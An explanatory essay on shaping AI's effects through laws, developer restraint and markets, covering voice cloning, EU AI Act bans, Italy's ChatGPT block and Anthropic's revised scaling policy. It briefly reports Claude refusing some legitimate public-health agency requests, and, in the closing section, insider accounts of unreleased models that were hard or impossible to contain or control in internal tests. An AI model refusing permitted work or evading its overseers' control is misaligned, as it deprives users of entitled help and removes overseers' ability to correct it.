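# Laws, developer restraint and markets as ways to shape AI's effects on society, and whether one developer's restraint changes the outcome

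## Three ways to shape AI's effects, and what it means to change an outcome

AI's effects on a society depend on what people build, sell and use. A government can ban certain systems or uses by law. A company that trains AI models can choose to hold something back. Or both can leave buyers and sellers to find out by trial which uses are worth having. These approaches usually operate at the same time and affect one another. A company's refusal to sell something may change little if a competitor soon sells the same thing, and a law may arrive only after sales have shown who is harmed. People in AI policy have long disagreed about whether one company's restraint makes any difference when no law requires it and rivals are free to carry on.

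The companies at the centre of that dispute are frontier developers, also called labs, which train some of the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta and xAI also train large models. The best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and are some months behind the leading models.

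### One product, three routes

Voice cloning illustrates these routes. A cloning model takes a short recording of a person and generates new speech that sounds like them. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes OpenAI's version, Voice Engine, which needed a single 15-second sample. Doctors testing it used the audio from a school-project video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. People also use voice cloning for fraud and political deception. Fortune (2024) noted that New Hampshire authorities were investigating robocalls, sent to thousands of voters, that mimicked President Joe Biden. In October 2026, police described scammers who had cloned a sheriff's voice to impersonate him (Cole, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, 2026).

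Lawmakers can forbid some of this. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, outlawed robocalls that use AI-generated voices, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. Tennessee went further with the *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, in force since July of that year. The act gives every individual a property right in their own voice and treats a simulation of that voice as the voice itself.

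A developer can also decline to sell a product. OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022, began testing it privately with partners a year later, and in March 2024 chose to preview the model without releasing it widely. Its partners had to obtain the original speaker's explicit consent, tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and keep individual users from creating voices of their own. This was unilateral restraint, since no law required OpenAI to hold the product back and no rival had agreed to do the same. OpenAI has since loosened that restraint. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access for OpenAI's business customers, though still only for those the company deems eligible. OpenAI's documentation from autumn 2026 keeps that limit and adds a requirement that the speaker record a set sentence of consent. The request fails if the speaker departs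 from the script.

The remaining route is market discovery, in which many separate trials, purchases and failures sort good uses from bad ones without a central decision. Fortune pointed out that start-ups were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI held back. A year later, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined six products and found that four lacked basic steps against cloning someone without permission. NBC Miami reported that those four only asked customers to tick a box stating that the speaker had agreed, while a fifth, Resemble AI, required live recording, which the testers got round by playing recorded audio from a computer. Only Descript had a somewhat effective barrier, a spoken consent statement of the kind OpenAI now uses.

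So the market had produced a workable safeguard, but most sellers had not adopted it. One likely reason is that the person whose voice a customer copies usually has no part in the sale, and so cannot take their business elsewhere. The market had also produced good uses that a cautious developer might not have thought of. Even within OpenAI's small trial, outside partners came up with many of the applications, including coaching for community health workers in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya.

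### Who can act, and when

The developer acts first, choosing the training data, what the model will be able to do and how to release it. Downstream users, the businesses and people who build on or use a model that someone else trained, then decide what to do with it. Governments can step in at any stage, with rules for developers, for sellers or for the person who places the fraudulent call. Members of the public are involved as customers, voters and potential victims. In August 2026 more than 80 performers asked the British government to make a person's voice a legal right, a campaign that The News International covered in *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). Data providers, cloud providers and the platforms that host models are in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, finds that each of these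 parties has its own opportunities to manage risk but that they share little information with one another.

How long the developer keeps any control over a model depends on how it releases the model. If customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the product. It can do none of this with an open-weight model, because the weights are a file, and anyone who downloads it has a complete working copy that runs on hardware the developer does not own. They can also train the copy further and remove its safeguards.

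According to the project page for *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft published a text-to-speech system on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September after discovering that people were using it in ways it had not intended. By then others had made copies, and the model stayed available on public hosting sites and in versions that volunteers maintained. An open-weight developer therefore has to exercise nearly all its useful restraint before release. For instance, it can remove harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this method useful but prone to errors in deciding what to remove.

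### Capability, use and pace

Arguments about restraint go wrong when people mean different things by it. Restraint could mean limiting a capability, such as producing any person's voice from a short sample, or limiting a use, such as placing robocalls in that voice. It could also mean slowing the pace at which developers build more capable models of every kind.

Tennessee's act addresses both use and capability. One clause regulates use by making a person liable for publishing or performing an individual's voice while knowing that the individual had not authorized it. The next clause comes close to regulating capability. It covers anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a particular, identifiable individual's voice. On a plain reading, this narrow clause covers a product built to imitate one named singer but may not cover a general cloner that copies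 whatever voice a customer uploads, because the cloner's primary purpose isn't to produce any particular individual's voice. A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would likewise let people sue over unauthorized replicas and over certain products or services that produce them, as the legal blog Byte Back (2026) explains.

A ban on the capability would stop the sheriff's impersonators, if it worked, but it would also have left the young patient without a voice. A ban on the use spares the patient but leaves the tool on sale, and it deters only people whom the authorities can find. Developers can sometimes avoid this trade-off by restricting only part of the capability. OpenAI lets every customer of its programming interface generate a new voice from a written description ("a calm, reassuring adult voice") but lets only approved customers copy a voice from a recording. Most companies that want a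 pleasant voice for a telephone assistant need only a generated one.

Slowing AI development is different because it holds back good and bad capabilities alike, including ones that nobody has foreseen. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urges the US government to back an international framework able to slow AI development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, an Axios article, describes the difficulty they see, which is that every lab might be safer if all slowed down together, but a lab that slows alone risks losing its position to those that do not. The signatories accept that this risk is too great for any single lab to slow down first. If they are right about the risk, the question remains what a lab would achieve by slowing down alone.

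### Counting what one developer changes

To say that restraint changed an outcome is to compare what happened when the developer held back with what would have happened if it had not. This counterfactual comparison is easy to get wrong in both directions. A developer may take credit for preventing all the harm its product would have caused, even though the customers it turned away can buy from competitors. A critic may answer that somebody else will do it anyway, without asking how soon or how the developer's example affects others.

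A simple account keeps these considerations apart:

**Change in harm avoided = h(1 − s) + i**

Here *h* is the harm that the developer's own supply would have caused over a stated period. The replacement rate, *s*, is the fraction of that supply that others provide instead during the same period, from 0 if nobody replaces any of it to 1 if others replace all of it from the first day. The term *i* is the harm avoided because the developer's restraint leads other developers to hold back too. It is negative if they speed up instead.

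Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voice cloner would cause 100 units of harm a year at a steady rate, and its maker withholds it. For five months nobody offers an equivalent, and then a competitor supplies every customer the maker would have had. Others have filled seven of the twelve months, so *s* is 7/12, or about 0.58, and the harm avoided is 100 × 5/12, or about 42 units. If the maker's restraint also leads a rival to shelve a cloner it was about to launch, which would have caused 30 units of harm, the harm avoided rises to about 72 units. If rivals instead respond by rushing out products that cause 50 units of extra harm, the total falls to about −8 units, meaning the restraint has increased harm overall.

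| Invented case, over one year | h(1 − s) | i | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others supply everything from the first day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Others supply everything after five months | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| The same, and one rival holds back too | 42 | 30 | 72 |
| The same delay, but rivals rush | 42 | −50 | −8 |

The formula assumes that a replacement does as much harm per customer as the original. Voice cloning gives some reason to doubt this, because customers OpenAI turns away may each do more damage with a seller whose only safeguard is a tick-box than they would under OpenAI's consent check. If the replacement causes 50% more harm per customer, the 42 units in the example shrink to about 12. The formula also leaves out the benefits that patients and health workers lose when a developer holds back, although replacement reduces that loss in the same way as it reduces the gain.

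Researchers who study open-weight models use a closely related idea called marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the risk that an open release adds compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. For such a model, *s* is close to 1, so *h*(1 − *s*) is close to zero. The framework also acknowledges that most evaluations still don't compare models with such a baseline.

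That argument is sound for one developer at one moment, but misleading when every developer relies on it. Imagine ten companies selling the same cloner, each able to take on the customers of any one that quits. Each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change nothing, yet the harm would end if all ten withdrew. The 2025 report warns of a version of this that happens over time, the "boiling frog" problem, in which each release adds only a little to the one before but the additions build up into a danger that nobody would have accepted in one step. This is the main reason to care about *i*, and about common rules, which limit every developer at once. In a formal race model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), one lab that slows down alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule at the same level would bring.

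Values of *s* are hard to find and depend on what the developer withheld. Replacement can be very quick. Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* that after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, OpenAI announced within hours a deal to supply models for classified networks. For voice cloning, *s* was probably high from the start because start-ups already offered it. Not every large developer followed OpenAI's example closely, and xAI now offers cloning from a clip of up to two minutes.

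### What a delay is worth

If a competitor is certain to release a replacement, whether holding back prevents harm or only postpones it depends on what happens during the delay. Suppose that all the harm from the invented cloner comes from fraud against banks that identify customers by voice. The banks need twelve months to switch to another method, after which the harm stops. If they start work only when a cloner goes on sale, a five-month delay moves the twelve months of fraud later, but the harm over two years is still 100 units. A count that stopped after one year would show 42 units avoided. If the banks instead start on the day the developer announces what it has built and why it is withholding it, they have only seven months of work left when the competitor's cloner goes on sale, and the harm totals 58 units instead of 100.

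OpenAI made this case for its own restraint in 2024. It urged banks to phase out voice-based authentication, called for public education about deceptive AI content and better ways of tracing where a recording came from, and said people needed to understand the technology "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since used the same reasoning to say that developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) supports this reasoning. It argues that any estimate of marginal risk should anticipate how defences will change in response to a new risk, since a harm that is serious today may be minor once people have adapted.

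The value of a delay therefore depends largely on people the developer does not control, who may act slowly. OpenAI's list in March 2024 also included policies to protect individuals' voices. Tennessee's legislature had passed its act three weeks earlier, so the announcement did not cause it. In Britain, performers were still petitioning for a right to such protection two years and five months later.

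## Laws that ban AI capabilities or uses

A ban has an advantage over anything OpenAI did with Voice Engine because it also binds the sellers who only asked customers to tick a box. A capability ban forbids making or supplying a system that can do a certain thing, while a use ban forbids only using a system for a certain purpose.

The main example is Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), and at first prohibited eight practices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment that the EU passed in July 2026, puts the current number at ten. The two additions, which cover sexual deepfakes of real people and child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026.

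### How Article 5 works

Companies have to be able to tell from a ban whether they are breaking the law, so Article 5 names each banned practice and then limits what the ban covers. The table paraphrases the current text, using the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Practice | What narrows the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques | Must distort a decision and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm |
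| Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | Same test of distortion and harm |
| Making realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person | Only without that person's explicit consent |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Exception where national law provides a defence, as for police work |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | Only if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
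| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face-recognition databases from scraped images | Only untargeted scraping |
| Inferring emotions | Only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets |
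| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Exceptions for finding victims and missing persons, imminent threats and suspects in serious crimes |

The act divides responsibility between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them other than for private purposes. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that seven of the original eight bans apply to supplying a system as well as using it. The eighth, on live biometric identification, forbids the police to use such a system but does not forbid a company to sell it. Because private users are not deployers, Article 5 doesn't apply to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, though criminal law may. Article 5 does apply to the company that supplied the app. The act also exempts military systems and research done before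 a product goes on sale. Free and open-source systems are exempt from many of the act's duties but must still comply with Article 5.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the breach. Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. But an employee whose employer secretly runs emotion-recognition software on the office cameras may never find out, and so may never complain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as "highly fragmented and decentralized". The 2026 amendment centralised part of enforcement by widening the role of the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. With some exceptions, the office now has sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both the model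 and the system.

A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined no more than €140,000. The lower limit protects honest small firms from ruin, but it also weakens the deterrent for a small business that makes its money from sexual deepfakes.

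The act covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and foreign providers and deployers whose system's output is used in the EU. But a fine would be hard to collect from an anonymous website with no European assets. The EU has most leverage over companies that want to keep their European customers, and over the importers and distributors within its borders.

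There has been little enforcement to judge. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and as of mid-2026, AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reported no formal action over a prohibited practice. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists investigations by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators into AI-generated sexual images, including those from xAI's Grok, but these began before the new ban applied and so must rest on other laws. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* was still describing a "first enforcement test" for the EU's AI rules, and it concerned incidents at AI labs. The absence of cases could mean that companies dropped the forbidden practices in time, or that the authorities have not looked hard. Determining which would require data on how common the practices were before and after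 the bans took effect.

### Why most of the list concerns uses

Whether a practice is illegal under Article 5 usually depends on facts outside the AI system. An image generator can draw a realistic naked body, but the picture's legality depends on whether the person shown consented. A manager may not use emotion-recognition software to rank employees' enthusiasm, but the same software may be lawful for medical or safety reasons. As with voice cloning, a law that removed the capability would also remove the permitted uses.

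This problem grows when one model can do thousands of things. A legislature can ban a single-purpose machine by describing it, but a general-purpose model, as the AI Act defines it, can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and the same skill often serves many of them. Knowledge of human anatomy, for example, helps a model produce medical illustrations and virtual clothes fittings as well as fake nudes. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for AI, that even a system's creators may not know all its capabilities at first. A strict capability ban would require a developer to show that no request, added tool or further training could bring out the forbidden skill.

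Lawmakers can avoid this by regulating something easier to measure, such as the cost of training, but the measure may stop tracking the danger. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model at the time, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. That figure excludes earlier research, but the comparison still shows how quickly a fixed threshold can fail to cover the models it was meant to cover.

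The EU's newest bans try a compromise. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, states that the ban on sexual deepfakes should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the law if three things are true together:

- Making the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system.
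- A user can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

So a system's legality depends on what an ordinary user can get out of the finished product. A company that sells an image generator doesn't break the law if it filters requests, checks the images and closes the accounts of people who abuse the service. A company that sells one built on an equally capable model without any safeguards does. The required safeguards should also improve over time, since they are adequate under the regulation only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the older bans had already made providers responsible for not releasing a system "reasonably likely" to serve a prohibited purpose, even if the system is meant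 for general use.

This compromise works less well for open-weight models, because users can train the safeguards away. The regulation calls for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, and there may be very few of these once people have downloaded it. The regulation's effect on these models will depend largely on how much retraining counts as a "significant" modification.

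For some capabilities, no compromise of this kind would be enough. Winter and Bullock point out that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons and punish only those who misused them. Punishment afterwards does little good when one misuse could kill a great many people. The case for a capability ban is therefore strongest where the first misuse would be catastrophic and developers can separate the dangerous skill from the useful ones. Neither condition clearly holds for sexual deepfakes, although they do terrible damage to individuals.

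### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy provides the best natural experiment on an AI ban. On 1 April 2023, its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The block lasted about four weeks and covered every use of ChatGPT, but no other product.

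Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, the largest website for sharing and developing code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block (27–30 March) and four after it (3–6 April). They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. The method assumes that, without the block, Italian output would have changed by the same amount as output in the other countries.

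They found no significant effect on overall output. On an average day about 23% of users recorded some productive activity, and the block raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, less than the standard error of 0.8. But users became less likely to do one routine task, closing issues (marking reported bugs or requests as resolved). The chance that a user closed one fell by 0.45 percentage points from a base of 1.4%.

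Less experienced programmers (those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later) did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to record output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Among the explanations Kreitmeir and Raschky consider are that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often produced faulty code, which beginners struggled to spot, and that it distracted them. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of how a block would affect programmers today.

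*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version since replaced by the 2024 paper, reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in two working days. That figure can mislead because "output" meant the chance that a user published a software release, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 2.4%, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. The same users' total activity did not change significantly. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week. These estimates are so far apart that the Italian case can't support a confident claim about how much the block reduced programmers' productivity.

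The evidence that people tried to get round the block is more consistent. Many would have used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how many Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. Searches, measured relative to their peak, were 52.2 percentage points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged 20.6 points above it over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are harder-to-detect entry points to an anonymous browsing network, rose by about 9.4%. *Beyond Code* also shows VPN searches rising during the block and returning to normal afterwards. However, not everyone who searches for a VPN uses one, and nobody had daily figures on VPN use.

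The block can show that determined users will quickly look for a way around a national barrier to a single online service. It is weak evidence about the effects of banning a whole capability, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, which made replacement easy in the terms of the earlier formula. Four working days is also too short a time to show whether firms would have changed their software, moved staff or found other suppliers.

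Neither study measured whether the block protected people's personal data, which was the regulator's aim. It may have done so better than the VPN figures suggest. Although users could get around the block with a VPN, OpenAI could not reopen its service in Italy without satisfying the regulator. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and addressed the regulator's concerns within a month.

### Objections to bans

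Critics argue that regulators know too little to choose well what to ban. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and critics say officials likewise cannot see most of the ways people use a general model. They also say officials are bad at forecasting. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made largely obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

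This objection is strongest against bans on harms that nobody has yet seen. The EU added sexual deepfakes to Article 5 only after "nudification" apps had spread widely, so its legislators didn't need to predict the harm. But people are harmed while legislators wait. The new ban applied two and a half years after the EU adopted the original act in June 2024.

Rules also become outdated. A legislature can respond by letting an agency update the details, as Winter and Bullock recommend for defining which models count as "frontier", or by amending the law itself. Article 5 is already subject to regular review. But frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan. When governments were negotiating the 2026 amendment, Finland told the Council of the EU that adding prohibited practices would reduce predictability and delay the rest of the package. Ireland supported the addition.

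A third complaint is that regulation favours large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over more sales. The European Union conceded part of this in 2026, when it relaxed a duty to ensure that staff understand AI after finding that the duty was a particular burden on smaller firms. That year it also postponed the act's requirements for high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, by 12 to 16 months, because late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

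Unlike those duties, a ban on scoring citizens by their behaviour costs almost nothing to obey for a company that has never done it. The ban on sexual deepfakes is more likely to help incumbents, because every general image generator now needs filters and abuse detection, and a small provider has fewer customers to pay for them. The requirement that safeguards be reasonable for the particular system reduces this advantage but probably does not remove it.

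The strength of the objection that activity will move abroad depends on where the harm falls. If a company stops selling emotion-recognition software to European employers and sells it elsewhere, European workers still gain. The act exempts research before a product goes on the market, so Article 5 also gives labs little reason to move research out of Europe. The objection is much stronger for dangers that cross borders. Winter and Bullock argue that if democracies restricted AI research, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue it, so the overall risk of catastrophe might not fall. A national ban cannot solve this problem, which would require a common rule that binds developers in several countries and a way to check that they obey it.

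Even a badly enforced ban can bind people who would never restrain themselves voluntarily. The maker of a nudification app will not give up its only product because OpenAI shows restraint. Most of the voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested did not copy their more careful competitors. A law can make a safeguard a condition of selling, which also protects a careful company from losing customers to a careless one.

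Laws also have a democratic authority that a company's rules lack. Elected representatives in the European Parliament and governments in the Council approved the new bans. The regulation acknowledges that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but argues that this is justified. When a developer decides what its customers may do, voters have no comparable way to overrule it. This argument weakens as legislators hand more decisions to officials, and it does not apply to people in other countries who are affected by the law but had no vote.

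### Preparing powers in advance

Winter and Bullock propose that governments hold off on heavy regulation for now but spend freely on the ability to regulate well later. Under this approach, which they call radical optionality, governments wouldn't have to choose between a ban that may be wrong because it comes early and waiting until a ban may be useless. They argue that AI as significant as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that governments will need to oversee it even though nobody knows what it will be able to do. Building a competent agency takes years, so governments that wait for certainty would start too late.

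Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals concern information. Developers would publish their safety policies, report more sensitive findings privately to government and let independent auditors check both. Employees could report serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if the company had broken no law. Governments would test models themselves, help labs guard against theft and pay enough to hire experts. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be small, and estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

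They also favour if-then rules, which a legislature passes in advance but which take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. A law could, for instance, require a developer to stop supplying a model if government tests showed that it could help a novice build a biological weapon. This would save months of legislating in an emergency. Someone would still have to define the capability by writing the test and deciding what counts as a pass, but part of that work could be postponed until there is a real model to examine.

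One worry is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that powers to gather information are hard to abuse and that elected bodies should supervise the agencies. They leave wider emergency authority off their list because governments could abuse it, citing the US government's treatment of Anthropic after the company's contract dispute with the government. But without that authority, even a well-informed agency might have to wait for the legislature if a dangerous model appeared that no if-then rule covered. By their count, the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

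The EU has gone further towards giving its regulator powers in advance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers are separate from Article 5's list of prohibited practices, so the Commission can act against a model without waiting for an addition to that list. The EU may find expertise harder to supply than legal authority. Days before the powers began, the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

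## How one developer holds back, and what it costs

While the EU recruits its evaluators, many of the limits on a frontier model are set by its developer. A developer can hold back at any stage, from training a model to signing a contract for it. These choices differ in how much they cost and how easily customers can get around them.

### Ways of holding back

Withholding a finished model gives a developer the most control, since outsiders cannot use the model unless they steal its weights. But the developer earns nothing from training it has already paid for, and it may lose customers for good. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that each choose when to release. The first to release takes a larger share of the market, partly because customers build their own products around its model. Suppose, for illustration, that this share is 70%. Ignoring the benefit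 of earning money sooner, the second firm would need a model worth 2.3 times as much to customers (0.7 ÷ 0.3) to earn what it would have earned by releasing first. In practice, the advantage of releasing first is probably smaller where customers can switch models easily.

A staged release costs less. The developer gives the model to a small group, watches what they do with it and then decides whether to let in more people, as OpenAI did with Voice Engine. The developer loses some early sales but can still stop the release if something goes wrong. People outside the group can buy a competitor's product or borrow access from someone inside. If the last stage is to publish the weights, the developer loses control of the model at that point.

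Some developers sell only to customers they have vetted. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with its Mythos model, which it first offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Vetting keeps out people with no legitimate purpose, but it can also exclude small firms and independent researchers who cannot easily prove theirs. The developer must also trust approved customers not to pass on what the model produces.

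A developer can instead sell a model widely and make it refuse certain requests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to follow human values, runs separate safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes users agree to a usage policy. Refusals can also block legitimate users. In 2025 commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency. After a refusal, users can reword the request, try another company's model or retrain an open-weight one.

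Usage terms matter most where the developer can't see what its customers are doing. The US military runs a version of Claude on systems where Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. If the contract forbids a use, Anthropic has to rely on the military to comply. If a customer rejects the terms, the developer can refuse the sale and stay out of the work, but the customer can take it to a competitor.

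All these measures limit who can use a model or what for. A developer can also keep the model for its own staff, which gives up sales but still lets it use the model for research. Or it can pause training, so that it never creates the more dangerous model. A pause is the most expensive choice, because chips and researchers stand idle or move to other work, and customers drift to rivals whose next models are better. Users can't get round a pause, because the model doesn't exist, but they can still build on whatever those rivals release.

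### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause under certain conditions. The policy was an early example of a frontier safety policy, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

The policy was based on what *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an unofficial summary, calls "if-then" commitments. They work like the if-then rules that Winter and Bullock propose for governments. Anthropic named dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model with each one would need, then tested its models as they improved. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before the safeguards were ready.

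This put off the expensive part until tests showed it was needed, so people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could support the same policy. It also gave Anthropic's engineers a reason to finish the safeguards, because they could not have the next model without them. Anthropic still considers that pressure one of the policy's successes.

But the company could rewrite the policy, and did so several times. In October 2024 it extended one of the intervals that trigger a full assessment from three months of accumulated improvements to six. The company's summary of that version still included a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

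Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic writes of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, that term means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

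- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- **Every competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have such models, or soon will, can make that same argument. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

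For less capable models, Anthropic still promises particular safeguards whatever its rivals do, including filters against requests for help with biological weapons.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories see the same dilemma. Qi quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs kept advancing. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

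The remaining promises partly fit the earlier formula. A delay prevents the most harm when rivals are far behind, because replacement is slow, and Anthropic loses little by matching its rivals when all of them are careful. But the policy contains no promise to delay if even one close competitor is careless, which may be the usual situation while several labs are near the frontier. Anthropic could then go ahead with a model it considers dangerous. It would have to publish its reasoning and, if the argument depended heavily on what rivals were doing, get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

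Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for AI regulation, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He called Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. He also blamed the companies for the race they now cite as a reason to loosen their promises, arguing that they could have pushed to make those promises law.

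Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. He points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, though he accepts that people could easily think the company had bound itself. This is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith, but it also means that the promise was never firm enough for governments to rely on when deciding how much regulation they needed. Anthropic had published four more versions by 8 July 2026, and the latest still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

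### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some models should ever go on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who feared that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. They described unreleased models that were far more capable than anything on the market and had been difficult, sometimes impossible, to contain or control even in internal tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

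These accounts come from unnamed insiders, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the failures were. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

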